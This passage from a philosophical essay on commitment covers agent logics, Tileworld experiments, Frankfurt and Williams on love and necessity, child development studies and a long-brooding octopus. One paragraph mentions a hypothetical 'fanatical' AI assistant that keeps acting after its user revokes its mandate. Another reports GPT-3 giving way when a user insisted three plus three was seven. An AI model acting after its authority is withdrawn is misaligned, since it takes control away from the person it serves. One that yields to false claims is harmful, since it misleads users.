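The axioms specify which beliefs release an agent from its goal, but not how often the agent should check whether it has reason to form them. A single-minded robot that never reads its messages will drive to the burned depot just as a blindly committed one will. But checking takes time, and Bratman argued that a habit of not reconsidering plans can be worthwhile even if it sometimes leads to a worse result.

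Researchers tested this idea in the Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent takes tiles to holes and avoids obstacles while objects appear and disappear. Pollack and Ringuette (*Introducing the Tileworld*, 1990) designed it so that they could adjust both the agent and its surroundings. In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version to compare "bold" agents, which seldom reconsider, with "cautious" ones, which reconsider often. They found that commitment could be an effective strategy, and that an agent's performance also depended on how fast its world changed, how much information it had, and how reliably its actions worked.

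In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld that gave the agent more to think about. The agent could earn extra points by matching the shapes of tiles to holes, stockpile tiles at particular places, and carry several tiles at once, though carrying more than one burned fuel faster. Her most committed agent seldom reconsidered its options before finishing its current plan, while the least committed always stopped to weigh any change it noticed. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination. She scored each agent by its "effectiveness", a normalised measure of the points it earned.

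More committed agents tended to score higher, although the differences were not enormous. The most committed agent's advantage over the least committed was largest when the world changed at a moderate rate. On a scale from 1 (slowest) to 60 (fastest), the difference was statistically significant at every tested rate from 3 to 50, but not at either end. Beyond a certain level, extra commitment made no difference.

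Pollack explains the pattern by weighing the time spent reconsidering against the good opportunities missed by ignoring options. In a slow world, few new options turn up and the agent has time to consider them all, so it gains little by ignoring some. In a faster world, there are more options and less time, so reconsidering does more harm. But in a very fast world, the agent fails at most of its tasks anyway, so missing a good opportunity matters more. At the fastest setting, both agents did very badly.

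These results support Bratman's view for agents that think slowly compared with how fast their world changes. If deliberation took no time, the savings that Pollack describes would disappear. In the strategy she was testing, an agent normally ignores options that conflict with its plans but still considers one that looks important enough. The winning policy was to reconsider rarely, but the results don't favour blind commitment, in which an agent refuses to give up a goal even after learning that it is impossible or pointless.

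### Goals that are never finished

By Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes the goal has not yet been achieved. But many commitments are to keep something true, which computer scientists call *maintenance goals*. A father who wants to keep his child safe usually believes she is safe already, so by this definition he has no persistent goal that she be safe. Pollack added a maintenance goal to the Tileworld by requiring the agent to keep up its fuel level, which it could do by refilling at a petrol station.

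Treating a maintenance goal as a series of achievement goals may work for a thermostat, which acts only when the room has cooled. It works less well for the father. On this view, he acquires the goal of getting his child out of danger whenever she is in it and drops that goal once she is safe, but he puts a gate across the stairs while she is still safe.

It is also hard to say when a maintenance goal should end. The agent never finishes achieving it, so something else has to end the commitment, such as the child growing up. Impossibility is also a poor condition for giving up. If the father's goal is that his daughter never be hurt, it becomes impossible the first time she breaks an arm, and a single-minded father could give it up. His goal must be something more like keeping her as safe as he can from now on.

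Rao and Georgeff recognise part of the problem. Their axiom that agents eventually drop every intention also applies to maintenance goals, so they suggest restricting it to intentions to perform actions. With that restriction, the father can keep his intention indefinitely, but the question of when he should stop remains open.

Another difficulty is that some agents will never find out whether they succeeded. Meyer and colleagues describe a general who sends a message and believes that he will never know whether it arrived. He can want it to arrive, but he expects never to hold either of the beliefs that would release him from the goal. Herzig and Longin therefore propose that an agent's goal should be to come to *believe* that the outcome is true, which means that the general can't have this goal at all. That seems too strict. A dying mother may put money in trust for her daughter's education,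 knowing that she won't live to see her daughter graduate. It would be odd to deny that the graduation is her goal, and even odder to say that she really wants to believe that her daughter has graduated.

### Commitments between agents

The office might also have a contract with the customer who ordered the parcel. Some computer scientists call this relation between two agents a "commitment", which is closer to a promise than to attachment to a goal. *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2019) writes it as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), meaning that the debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent becomes true. If the office agrees to deliver the parcel once the customer pays, the office is the debtor and the customer is the creditor.

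The rules for ending this kind of commitment depend on what has happened so far. The office can terminate the commitment by cancelling before the customer pays, but cancelling after she has paid violates it. She can release the office before or after paying. Goals, by contrast, are private in this theory, so an agent can terminate one of its own at any point without wronging anybody.

The same event can therefore affect a goal and a commitment differently. If the parcel burns after the customer has paid, the robot should stop trying to fetch it, but the office has violated its commitment because it can no longer deliver. If the customer no longer wants the parcel, she can release the office from its commitment, but a robot whose goal doesn't depend on her wanting the parcel will still fetch it.

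Telang and colleagues give rules for keeping an agent's goals and commitments consistent with each other. For example, an agent might adopt a goal to fulfil a commitment, or make a new commitment when an old one expires before its goal is met. They prove that under suitable rules agents' goals and commitments will converge on coherent states, but only by restricting the agents' freedom to drop them. Their work does not cover maintenance goals.

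Cohen and Levesque had sketched a different approach, in which one agent's intentions depend on its beliefs about another agent's intentions. The robot could then drop its goal once it believed that the customer had changed her mind. But a debtor may still owe something after both sides have privately lost interest. Telang and colleagues represent this more naturally by making the commitment a public fact about both parties.

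Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, proposes AI assistants that have lasting goals, stay with a person all day and act without waiting for instructions. Such an assistant acts under a "mandate", an authorisation that the person can revoke. Revoking it ends the assistant's authority to act for that person, even if its task is unfinished and still possible. In Cohen and Levesque's terms, the assistant's goals would have to be relative to the mandate, since a fanatical assistant would carry on after losing it.

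Ferreira also argues that an agent with a lasting intention must still decide when to act on it. An assistant might notice a critical warning at its user's work, a health alert because he hasn't moved for hours, and a stream of family messages about a school event. It should probably raise the warning at once, save the health alert for a pause, and summarise the messages later. It keeps all its commitments while it waits, so an agent's silence is poor evidence that it has given up. The proposal is theoretical, and Ferreira reports no experiments with a working assistant.

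### Objections to the logics

A patient having a tooth filled may be sure that it will hurt, but she doesn't intend to be in pain. Cohen and Levesque's logic has trouble distinguishing what she expects from what she intends. She chooses only among worlds that fit her beliefs, so if she believes that fillings always hurt, she is in pain in every world she chooses. Pain is therefore one of her goals, in the logic's thin sense of "goal".

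In Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent keeps a persistent goal until she believes that she has achieved it or never will. They use this definition to argue that a dental patient who expects a filling to hurt doesn't have the pain as a persistent goal. If she learns that a new anaesthetic works, she stops choosing futures with pain in them before she has suffered any or come to believe that she never will. But Rao and Georgeff point out that this argument holds only if her belief changes. A patient who always believes that fillings hurt will keep the pain as a goal until she feels it, so it meets the definition of a persistent goal.

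Their own logic avoids this by letting an agent's goals include worlds she doesn't believe possible, such as one where fillings are painless. She can still act on her belief that the filling will hurt, for instance by bringing a painkiller. This is an improvement, but it works by adjusting which worlds count. A more natural reason to deny that she intends the pain is that she would happily have the filling without it, even if she never gets the chance.

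The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in 1992 that Cohen and Levesque's agents can get what they want without doing anything. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent keeps a goal forever, and they define a persistent goal as one that an agent drops only after coming to believe it achieved or impossible. Suppose a robot has the persistent goal that a parcel arrive, and never comes to believe this impossible. It must eventually drop the goal, so it must first come to believe that the parcel has arrived. If its beliefs about whether the parcel has arrived are always true, then the parcel arrives, even if the robot does nothing.

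Creel and colleagues reply by adding the assumption that agents don't put things off forever. Unless the robot comes to believe that its goal is impossible, it will eventually form a plan that it thinks will succeed and intend to carry it out. This rules out the robot in the cupboard, but only by assuming that committed agents act, which one might have hoped would follow from the definition.

Singh also noticed that an agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. A robot that has just rung a bell believes it has just done that, so ringing the bell can't be a persistent goal. Creel and colleagues answer that people intend actions to get particular results. A lumberjack swings his axe again to make a deeper cut, and someone who rings an alarm twice wants to warn whoever can hear it the second time.

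A more general problem is that, as Rao and Georgeff admit, an agent in their system believes every logical truth and even intends every one. This affects when an agent gives up a goal. For centuries people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a compass and straightedge, and many of them were surely committed to this goal. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved it impossible in 1882. An agent that believed the axioms of mathematics and everything that follows from them could never have had the goal.

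Creel's 2005 thesis, *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, defends Cohen and Levesque's theory as a specification for designing artificial agents and says it doesn't have to describe human minds. But Cohen and Levesque say that their principles "approximate a theory of human action". Even if the theory is only a specification, no real machine can fully meet it, because no machine can work out all the consequences of its beliefs. A designer can still apply the theory's rule about when to stop pursuing a goal to whatever the machine has inferred.

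The logics also don't explain why an agent keeps its goal until one of the conditions for dropping it is met. Claire and a single-minded robot could satisfy the same axiom, even though she keeps going because she wants to defend vulnerable people and the robot keeps going because somebody programmed it to. The relativised version can include the agent's reasons, but Meyer and colleagues concede that this open-ended condition makes it hard to say anything general. Rao and Georgeff leave the reconsideration of intentions to other work.

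Whether an agent can choose to give up its goal may not matter much to an engineer, because she decides what goals a robot has and what should make it give them up. No one made those decisions for a parent who finds that he can't abandon his child. We could list the circumstances in which he would give up, which might be very few, without learning whether he had any choice.

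## Must a commitment be chosen?

Imagine a violinist called Peter whose daughter, Nell, has seizures in her sleep, so somebody has to sit up with her. Peter gives up his place in an orchestra to do it. After six years of broken nights, he has a weak heart and very little money. When a friend praises his sacrifice, Peter is puzzled and says he had no alternative. He knows that a residential home nearby had a room for Nell, that his sister had offered to take her, and that nothing physically prevented him from walking out, but he still insists that he couldn't have done anything else.

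If he is right, he is about as firmly attached to Nell's welfare as anyone could be to a goal, yet he seems to have had no say in it. That is awkward for anyone who thinks people have to commit *themselves*.

### Frankfurt on caring and love

In *Autonomy, Necessity, and Love*, Harry Frankfurt (2009) describes actions that a person must perform even though nobody coerces him and he controls his body. These actions are "wholly voluntary", but he has no real alternative to them.

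Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, distinguishes caring about something from merely wanting it. You may be happy to act on an idle urge to flick away a crumb, but you wouldn't mind if the urge disappeared. When you care about something, you also want to go on wanting it. You would consider it a lapse to neglect the desire, and you would try to revive it if it began to fade. Caring therefore involves a commitment to the desire itself, which gives the desire a better chance of lasting.

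People can also disown their desires. Frankfurt imagines feeling a sudden urge to kill the son he loves. He rejects the urge, so his son's death isn't one of his goals, and he doesn't have even a weak reason to kill him. For a desire to be his own, a person has to accept it, even if only "in weary resignation", but he needn't have produced it. On this view, it doesn't matter how Peter came to care about Nell, as long as he accepts that he does.

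Love is a kind of caring that people can't start or stop just by deciding to, although they can sometimes take steps that make it more or less likely. The lover cares about the good of a particular individual for that individual's own sake. *What can we learn about romantic love from Harry Frankfurt’s account* illustrates this with Josie, who loves Jason, a political activist with a good sense of humour, and wouldn't exchange him for his brother Jerry, who is funnier and more politically active. Similarly, Peter wouldn't exchange his daughter Nell for a healthier one.

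According to Frankfurt, parents usually see their children as valuable because they love them, rather than the other way round, and some parents love children in whom they see no particular merit. Love can therefore give someone reasons to act without itself being based on a reason. If sitting up will keep Nell safe, Peter's love for her gives him a reason to do it, and he doesn't have to ask whether he has one.

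This nearly reverses Alonso's view that people's commitments are robust because people endorse strong reasons for them. If somebody asks Peter why he stays, he will mention her seizures, and they are a good reason. His neighbour knows about them too, yet sleeps through the night. The seizures matter so much to Peter because he already loves her.

Frankfurt uses the term "volitional necessity" for what a person can't help willing. Peter can't help loving Nell, so he can't help treating her needs as powerful reasons to act. Some actions become "unthinkable" for him, even though he has the strength and skill to perform them. Suppose he decides, after careful thought, that Nell would do just as well in the residential home and that he ought to accept the room. When he sits down with the forms, he finds that he can't sign them. He still thinks accepting the room would be best, but he can't bring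 himself to act on that judgment. Alonso's runner, by contrast, stays at home once she judges that the reasons against running are stronger.

The necessity needn't be permanent. Frankfurt thinks that a few attachments, such as the love of staying alive, belong to human nature and never change, but that love for particular people can come and go. Peter might resist every argument for leaving and still find in ten years that he has stopped caring. His commitment could hardly be stronger by Alonso's test of robustness, which is whether it withstands new reasons. It may be much weaker against exhaustion or the passage of time, which can weaken love without giving him a reason to stop loving.

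Frankfurt also says that love is a matter of the will and doesn't require any particular feeling. Nimtz (2000) objects that love without emotion lacks the features that explain love's role in people's lives. That may be right about love, but an account of commitment is better if it doesn't require feelings, because after six years Peter may feel little besides tiredness and still be unable to leave.

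### Addicts, and fathers who want to leave

An addict may also say that he couldn't have done otherwise. Frankfurt replies that an addict gives in to his craving unwillingly, because it forces him to, whereas a lover wholeheartedly supports what his love requires. The power that moves the lover is his own, even though he too may be unable to resist it.

However, Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes a willing addict, who is glad of his addiction and would try to restore it if it weakened. He seems to care about his drug, and he also can't resist it. Frankfurt could answer that the craving doesn't depend on the addict's approval and would drive him to the drug even if he came to hate it. Love is supposed to be different, in that its necessities bind the lover partly because he can't help supporting them.

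The parent who wishes he could leave is therefore an important test. Frankfurt admits that people are endlessly ambivalent about what they love, but to keep his discussion simple he stipulates that a lover never is. Reservations would show that the person's love had already weakened or had never been wholehearted.

But a parent who says "I wish I could leave" may have no reservations about his child. He may only want a rest. Rothwell (2025) observes in *Ulysses Rebound* that we don't conclude a man isn't a committed father because he sometimes wants time away from his children. Or he may hate the illness. Frankfurt says that people miserable enough to want to die still love life, and would prefer to end only the misery if they could. Similarly, Peter may want the seizures to stop, and speak of leaving because he can't stop them.

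Suppose, though, that Peter thinks his attachment to Nell is ruining his life. He envies fathers who could sign the forms, and wishes he could take a pill that would make him one of them. He still gets up whenever Nell's alarm sounds, just as he did when he approved of his attachment. By Frankfurt's test he now resembles the unwilling addict, because he is driven by something he wants to be free of. If he still can't leave now that his approval has gone, it is hard to believe that his approval kept him there before.

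Frankfurt could say that guilt, or fear of what people would think, has replaced love, and in some families that will be true. But Peter might refuse to take the pill until he was sure that Nell would be safe and looked after. If so, his concern for her limits his wish to be free. An unwilling addict doesn't worry about what will happen to the heroin once he is cured. So even when neither approves of his condition, such a father and the addict differ in what they are trying to protect. If Peter would take the pill without a thought for Nell, his attachment looks much more like a compulsion.

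A father who does leave may feel that he has betrayed himself as well as his child. Anderson (2003), in *Autonomy and the Authority of Personal Commitments*, argues that Frankfurt can't properly explain the hold that a commitment has in such cases, because he bases its authority on the person's own will. Anderson appeals instead to constraints that hold between people. Frankfurt does allow that someone can betray what he loves, and himself with it, through "a shallow indulgence". But if Peter left, then leaving wasn't unthinkable for him, and he was wrong to say that he had no alternative. Frankfurt accepts that people often make this mistake, since it is hard to know what you can bring yourself to do until the moment comes.

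### Williams on what a person must do

In *Practical Necessity*, an essay in his collection *Moral Luck* (1981), the moral philosopher Bernard Williams distinguishes between deliberating and concluding "I must do this" and concluding that something would be best on balance. Someone who reaches the first conclusion has come to see that he can't take the alternatives, though somebody else might. He discovers something about himself as well as about his situation. When Peter found that he couldn't afford a night nurse, he may simply have realised that he was going to resign, without comparing resigning with staying in the orchestra.

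Williams describes the limit such a person discovers as neither simply outside him nor a product of his will, whereas Frankfurt places it within the will. The two also seem to disagree about the father who can't sign the forms. He deliberated and concluded that he should sign, so he apparently hasn't reached the kind of conclusion Williams describes, that he must keep Nell at home. He has only found that he can't sign.

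The phrase "one thought too many" comes from another essay in the collection, *Persons, Character and Morality*. Williams considers a man who can rescue only one of two people, and one is his wife. If his reason for saving her includes the thought that people in his situation are permitted to save their wives, he has had one thought too many. She might have hoped that knowing it was her would be enough.

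Frankfurt similarly says that something is wrong with a man who has to deliberate over whether to destroy the whole world to avoid a scratch on his finger (an example adapted from David Hume), even if he decides against it. If Peter weighed the costs and benefits before going to Nell during one of her seizures, we would doubt his commitment to her even if he went. He can still deliberate about whether to resign or hire a nurse, because he is then working out what her welfare requires.

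This is a problem for Korsgaard's claim that a committed person needs to be able to tell herself why she carries on. Alonso can accept the point more easily, since someone can endorse a reason without going over it each time he acts.

Williams also held that people's projects give them their reason to go on living. Frankfurt thinks this is true only of the seriously depressed. He says most people take up projects because they already intend to live and would prefer not to be bored. If he is right, most people's commitment to staying alive comes before their projects and is not adopted for the sake of any of them.

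Frankfurt goes further and argues that everyone needs some commitments of this unchosen kind, because our decisions would be arbitrary if there were nothing we couldn't help caring about. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* rejects this argument and argues that people can come to care about things autonomously while they have real alternatives. Someone who accepts that view can still agree that Peter is committed, while denying that everyone needs to be bound to something as he is.

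### Chang and Brewer on deciding to be committed

Although Chang traces commitment to an act of will, her account does not require Peter to have chosen. She allows several ways of becoming committed to a partner such as Harry. You might deliberately stop asking whether he is "the one" and resolve that he is, or you might reach the same resolution unconsciously, as your long-term plans come to include him. She also says that someone can be committed to a career in law without having decided on it at all, which she distinguishes from merely drifting into one. She requires only that people *could* in principle decide to make the commitment.

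Love as Frankfurt describes it fails this condition, because nobody can love just by deciding to. But a parent's commitment may meet it. Suppose Ines adopts a girl with the same illness as Nell. She hardly knows the girl when she signs the papers, but she has resolved to look after her whatever happens. Ten years later Ines, like Peter, has lost her career and her health and can't imagine leaving. If she could take on such a commitment by deciding to, then it is the kind people can decide to make, and Peter's would meet Chang's condition even though he never decided on it.

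This assumes that Peter and Ines have the same kind of commitment. Chang might say instead that Ines made a commitment and later came to love the girl, while Peter only ever had the love. But both parents would persist through much the same hardships for the same sort of goal. It would be strange to call only one of them committed because they began differently.

Chang also says that some commitments are "up to you", meaning that they aren't rationally required. A commitment can be up to you in this sense even if you are psychologically unable to give it up. Peter might be unable to bring himself to accept the room in the residential home, even though his reasons allow it. Chang doesn't claim that every commitment is up to the person who has it, so she could also accept that a mother has decisive reason to stay with a child who would die without her.

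Talbot Brewer's *Two kinds of commitments (and two kinds of social groups)* (2003) offers another way to count Peter as committed. Chang reads Brewer as separating promises from "internalist commitments", which come from the agent's own values and express dispositions that people can't directly control. Peter could then be committed to Nell because of what he values, whether or not people can choose what they value. But if commitments have to come from values, it is unclear what to say about a father who values his music more than his daughter yet finds that he can't leave her.

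### Rothwell's case against the agent-dependent condition

Rothwell denies that a commitment has to depend on the agent. She came to the question through a debate about whether a constitution can commit citizens who never agreed to it. Critics say it can't, because most citizens didn't choose it, and defenders try to show that they indirectly did. She argues that both sides accept an "agent-dependent condition", under which a commitment is real only if people impose it on themselves.

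Rothwell's main opponent is the philosopher Sam Shpall. In his example, Adam believes that everything in the Bible is true and that the Bible says the world was created in six days, so he is committed to believing that it was. Shpall traces this commitment to Adam's own beliefs. Rothwell replies that Adam didn't invent the rules of logic and doesn't control what follows from what he believes. He can escape the commitment only by giving up his belief in the Bible or by no longer trying to be rational. She thinks that the world can impose moral commitments too. Someone who happens upon a runaway trolley did nothing to cause the emergency, but he must either act or face judgment for not acting.

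Rothwell holds that a commitment is a relation between concepts, or between actions and what goes with them, and that we call a *person* committed only metaphorically. Some of these relations are *social*. They exist because people treat them as existing, as with criminal law, and a community could abolish them. Others are *natural* and hold whatever people think. Anyone who lives in the tundra must hunt to eat, because little grows there, and must follow the herds, because they migrate. She suspects that most commitments are a mixture of the two.

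Peter faces a mixture of this kind. The natural facts are that he needs sleep and that Nell's seizures come at night. The social facts are that the orchestra rehearses in the mornings and doesn't employ part-time violinists. Together, these mean he can't sit up with Nell and keep his job.

So when Peter says that he had no alternative, he may mean either that he couldn't abandon Nell, which Frankfurt tries to explain, or that he couldn't both look after her and stay in the orchestra, which Rothwell explains better. But a father who cared nothing for Nell and left on the first night couldn't have done both either. Rothwell is describing what a goal demands of anybody who pursues it, which is closer to the logical sense of commitment and doesn't show how firmly a person is attached to the goal.

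Rothwell might reply that the attachment of someone who was always going to stay is mere enthusiasm, which she says ordinary speakers confuse with commitment. But neither enthusiasm nor a relation between concepts is what stops Peter from signing the forms.

She also distinguishes three ways of dealing with a commitment. You *complete* it by doing what satisfies it, *break* it by failing to do so while it still stands, and *undo* it by removing the conditions that gave rise to it. If Peter stops sitting up at night because he has walked out, he has broken his commitment. If he stops because a new drug has ended the seizures, the commitment is undone. The distinction is also useful for attachments to goals, because stopping an activity doesn't show that someone has given up on anything.

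It can be hard to say whether someone has broken a commitment or the commitment no longer holds. Shpall imagines that President Obama promises ten billion dollars for green jobs and then diverts the money to the victims of a natural disaster. Shpall thinks Obama breaks a commitment without acting immorally. According to Rothwell, the disaster undoes the commitment, because Obama made it in calmer conditions. Rothwell's view seems too lenient. When the emergency is over, the people counting on the jobs could reasonably ask for the money, and it is hard to see why they could if nothing remained of the promise.

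Nobody can break or undo a natural commitment, in Rothwell's sense. Peter can't cancel his body's need for sleep, though he can ignore it for a while and damage his heart. A person's attachment to a goal is different, because people sometimes abandon what they are attached to. Even a parent who seems unable to do so may later lose the attachment.

### Origin, approval and the power to revoke

Saying that someone chose a commitment could mean that he decided to take it on, approves of having it, or can give it up. The accounts differ on which of these they require.

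| Account | Must he have decided on it? | Must he approve of it? | Must he be able to give it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt on love | No | Yes, wholeheartedly | No, and while he loves he can't bring himself to try |
| Williams on practical necessity | No | He must recognise it in his own deliberation, but he may regret it | No |
| Chang | No, but it must be the kind of thing people can decide to make | No, but he must will the other person's interests to be reasons | It ends if he stops willing, but he needn't find that easy |
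| Brewer, as Chang reads him | No | It must come from his own values | Not by direct control |
| Rothwell | No | No | No |

None of them requires an actual decision. Whether a commitment requires approval is more contested, but the father is a good reason not to require it. He resents his attachment but would still make sure that Nell was safe. His approval affects whether he can live with the commitment and think of it as his own, but he seems committed either way.

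The power to revoke a commitment may even make it less secure. Schaab's runner can release herself from her commitment to run. Peter has no such power over his attachment to Nell, and this is a large part of why she can rely on him.

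## Can an agent be committed without knowing it?

Peter knows that he can't leave Nell. He found out when he sat down with the forms and couldn't sign them, and he can tell a friend about it. Many agents that keep to a goal could say much less about their commitment. A woman may be devoted to her partner for a year before she notices it. A dog may badly want the roast it leaves on the table, but it probably can't ask itself whether it has good reason to leave it there. A robot fetching a parcel presumably has no experiences at all.

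The woman lacks only awareness of her commitment, and she might gain it with a moment's thought. The dog probably can't reflect on its motives, though few people doubt that it is conscious. If the robot is committed to anything, it is committed without being conscious. A definition of commitment could require awareness, reflection or consciousness, and each requirement needs its own argument.

### Motives that people don't know they have

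Alonso describes a third pre-law student, Tom, who does worse than he expected in his first two courses. Puzzled, he begins to wonder whether he cares about law school. He realises that he had never thought seriously about it and had been acting on an unconscious wish to please his parents. His real interests and prospects are in sports journalism, so he gives up law.

Alonso says that Tom intended to go to law school but was never committed to it. Since Tom didn't know about the wish, he couldn't treat it as a reason for going, and he hadn't endorsed any other reason. Alonso thinks this is why Tom's plan collapsed so easily.

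But we may hesitate to call Tom committed only because his plan is fragile. Suppose instead that the unconscious wish is strong. Tom retakes both courses, turns down a job at a sports paper and borrows money for tuition. When people ask why, he says vaguely that law seems right for him. By the test of robustness he is now more committed than Harold, even though Harold had a reason he endorsed. Alonso could reply that this Tom endorses a reason too, however vague. But that reason isn't what makes him persist, and Alonso relies on endorsement to explain why committed people persist.

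Perhaps Tom is really committed to pleasing his parents. If they told him they had always hoped he would become a journalist, he might drop law the same day, just as the sponsored runner would stop running once the money was gone. This explanation seems right, but it means Tom is committed to a goal he doesn't know he has.

Chang thinks people can become aware of a commitment some time after making it. You might drift into living with Harry and learn only when he falls ill that you would give him a kidney. This is harder to reconcile with her comparison between committing yourself and stipulating what a word means, because nobody stipulates a meaning without noticing. A word can acquire a settled meaning for someone through use, but that meaning comes from habit, whereas Chang thinks a commitment comes from the will.

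Even people who know that they are committed seldom know how far their commitment goes. Harold sincerely planned to become a lawyer, and until the invitation arrived he couldn't have known that a holiday would be enough to stop him. If commitment depends partly on what people would do in situations that never arise, they can't measure it by introspection. A definition that required people to know how committed they were would exclude nearly everybody.

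### Commitment before the concept

Young children raise a different problem, because they may know exactly what they have agreed to do without understanding what a commitment is. In *The Developmental Origins of Commitment*, Michael and Székely (2018) argue that children begin with a simpler "sense of commitment". Their account covers only commitments between individuals, and it starts with one agent who wants an outcome and needs another's help to get it. The first agent senses that the second is committed to the extent that she expects his help because she needs it to get what she wants. The second feels committed to the extent that he is moved by his belief that she expects his help.

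An agent can become committed by accident. In one example, Sam picks up a ball while tidying the living room, and his dog bounds over ready to play. Sam didn't mean to offer a game, but he may now feel that he ought to throw the ball. Michael, in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment*, gives a similar case of two colleagues who always smoke together during their afternoon break. They have never agreed to meet, but one feels committed to turning up because she knows the other expects her.

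Michael and Székely draw on experiments that Gräfenhain and colleagues published in 2009. An adult played a game with a child and then abruptly stopped. In one condition she had explicitly agreed to play, and in the other she had simply joined in. Three-year-olds protested significantly more when she had agreed. Two-year-olds protested equally in both conditions, about as much as three-year-olds did when she had agreed. The researchers then tempted the children away from the game with something more attractive. Children who had agreed to play were less likely to abandon the game, and those who did were more likely to take their leave, look back nervously or return.

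Older children can still be bad at applying the idea of obligation. In a 1988 study by Mant and Perner, children aged five to ten heard about a boy who failed to meet a girl at a swimming pool. Only the oldest group, with an average age of nine and a half, thought him naughtier if he had agreed to meet her than if he hadn't. Judging a character in a story may be harder than playing a game, so the gap between three and nine probably exaggerates how long understanding lags behind behaviour. Still, it seems unlikely that the three-year-olds stayed with the game because they had mastered the idea. Michael and Székely suggest that small children expect help from the start, and only later learn when they aren't entitled to it.

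So something much simpler than a theory of promising can hold a child to a joint activity. But even Sam's feeling of being committed requires him to believe that the dog expects something of him. This account doesn't cover a mother guarding her eggs, because the eggs expect nothing of her.

### Fleig-Goldstein on meta-reflection

Some philosophers think that commitment to a *norm*, such as honesty or not eating animals, requires much more. According to Akeel Bilgrami, a person committed to a norm must be prepared to criticise herself, or accept criticism from others, when she fails to live up to it, and to try to do better. That seems to require her to think about her own conduct. One might add that she must also think about how she judges her conduct, because she has to notice when her way of judging has gone wrong.

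Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that a "meta-reflective capacity" is both necessary and sufficient for commitment to a norm. This seems at first to be the stronger requirement, but he defines the capacity by behaviour. An agent has it with respect to some goal if, when internal limits such as its memory, energy or attention change, it changes its strategy to keep doing as well as it can.

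If flu left Ruth able to concentrate for only ten minutes at a time, she would show some of this capacity by swapping her grammar exercises for a few flashcards, then going back to the exercises when she recovered. Someone who kept staring at the grammar book without taking anything in, or who stayed with flashcards long after she was well, would show less of it. An observer can check this without knowing what Ruth thinks about herself or whether she is conscious. Fleig-Goldstein wants this kind of test because he is asking when AI systems could be responsible for what they do, and he doubts that anyone will soon be able to identify their beliefs and desires from their internal workings.

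He argues that the capacity is sufficient for commitment because being committed means doing one's best whatever happens, and an agent with the capacity persists when pursuing the goal becomes harder and does better when it becomes easier. He argues that the capacity is necessary because an agent that gives way at the first difficulty had "at most a flimsy aspiration".

On this view commitment comes in degrees. One vegan eats meat when she is very hungry and there is nothing else to eat, while another holds out until he is starving on a desert island. The second is more committed, because he would give way in only some of the conditions in which she would. But suppose one person gives way only when a restaurant has nothing else on the menu, and another only to avoid embarrassing a host. Neither set of conditions contains the other, so Fleig-Goldstein doesn't rank the two people. Comparing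 conditions this way improves on counting the situations in which someone would persist, which made the husband who cared only about his wife's money look more devoted than he was.

He also distinguishes failing to keep a commitment from having a goal with exceptions. Two vegans might both eat meat to avoid starving, but only one of them thinks she is doing wrong. If training or a drug strengthened her resolve, she might refuse the meat. The other would eat it even with stronger resolve, because he never aimed to avoid meat at the cost of his life.

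Fleig-Goldstein thinks that dogs can have weak commitments. Many trained dogs will take food from the table once the temptation grows or nobody is going to punish them, but some resist considerable temptation. He doesn't count a dog's guilty look as evidence of self-criticism, because studies have found that dogs also give this look when they have done nothing wrong but expect a scolding. He makes a similar argument about language models. GPT-3 often changed its answer when a user insisted that three plus three was seven, while the later GPT-4 kept giving the right answer, which he takes as a sign of a limited commitment to rational norms.

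Fleig-Goldstein's account is too permissive as a theory of commitment to norms. He starts from Bilgrami's claim that a committed person must be prepared to criticise themselves. But he says that a laptop switching to low-battery mode is engaging in meta-reflection, and a laptop isn't prepared to criticise itself. He accepts that a toaster would be committed to toasting if it went to the bread box when it ran out of bread and ordered more when the box was empty too. He is even willing to attribute a very weak commitment to a stream that finds its way round obstacles towards a basin. But a stream runs downhill at each point, and would run into a drain in the same way. Once we know the slope of the ground, saying that the water is trying to reach a basin tells us nothing more about where it will go.

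The test is more useful for commitment to goals, which needn't involve a standard for judging oneself. A father can be devoted to his daughter without ever asking whether he lives up to a norm of fatherhood. If self-criticism isn't essential to his commitment, its absence doesn't by itself rule out commitment in an animal mother.

### An octopus on a rock

Animal parents are a hard case for any definition of commitment because they can sacrifice a great deal while seeming to reflect on it very little. In some species of spider, the young eat their mother alive. Octopus mothers usually die once their eggs have hatched, and Robison, Seibel and Drazen (2014), in *Deep-Sea Octopus (Graneledone boreopacifica) Conducts the Longest-Known Egg-Brooding Period of Any Animal*, followed one that brooded her eggs for more than four years before they hatched.

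In April 2007, researchers sent a remotely operated vehicle to a rocky outcrop 1,397 metres down in a canyon off California and saw a female octopus moving slowly towards it. When they returned in May, they recognised her by her scars. She was on the rock, covering a newly laid clutch of eggs. They visited 18 times over the next four and a half years, and each time found her in the same place with her arms curled over the eggs. She was still there in September 2011, but a month later she had gone, leaving the tattered remains of between 155 and 165 empty egg cases. She had brooded for 53 months, while the longest period previously reported for an octopus was 14 months.

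The eggs need their mother, because without her they would suffocate or become fouled, and predators could easily get at them. Crabs and shrimps often gathered nearby, and she was seen pushing them away when they came too close. Twice the researchers used a gentle flow of water to lift the web between her arms and measure some eggs, and she stayed centred over the clutch. She ignored the pieces of crab they offered her. Over the years she shrank, her skin grew slack and pale, and her eyes clouded.

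This is extraordinary persistence, but the researchers watched one animal for a small fraction of the time. They never saw her eat or leave the eggs, but they can't rule out that she ate unfertilised eggs or some of the crabs she was guarding against. They can be more confident that females of the species don't normally abandon their eggs, because they had never found an unattended clutch and had earlier seen two other females stay in place for at least 8 and 20 months.

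The review *Alternative Animal Models of Aging Research* describes how an organ called the optic gland makes a mother octopus stop eating while she broods her eggs, through steroids and changes in insulin signalling. If researchers remove the gland, she lives longer but doesn't care for her eggs.

She may be committed even if a gland keeps her there. Peter's attachment to Nell also depends on his brain and hormones. If an operation could end it, he would still have been committed to Nell beforehand.

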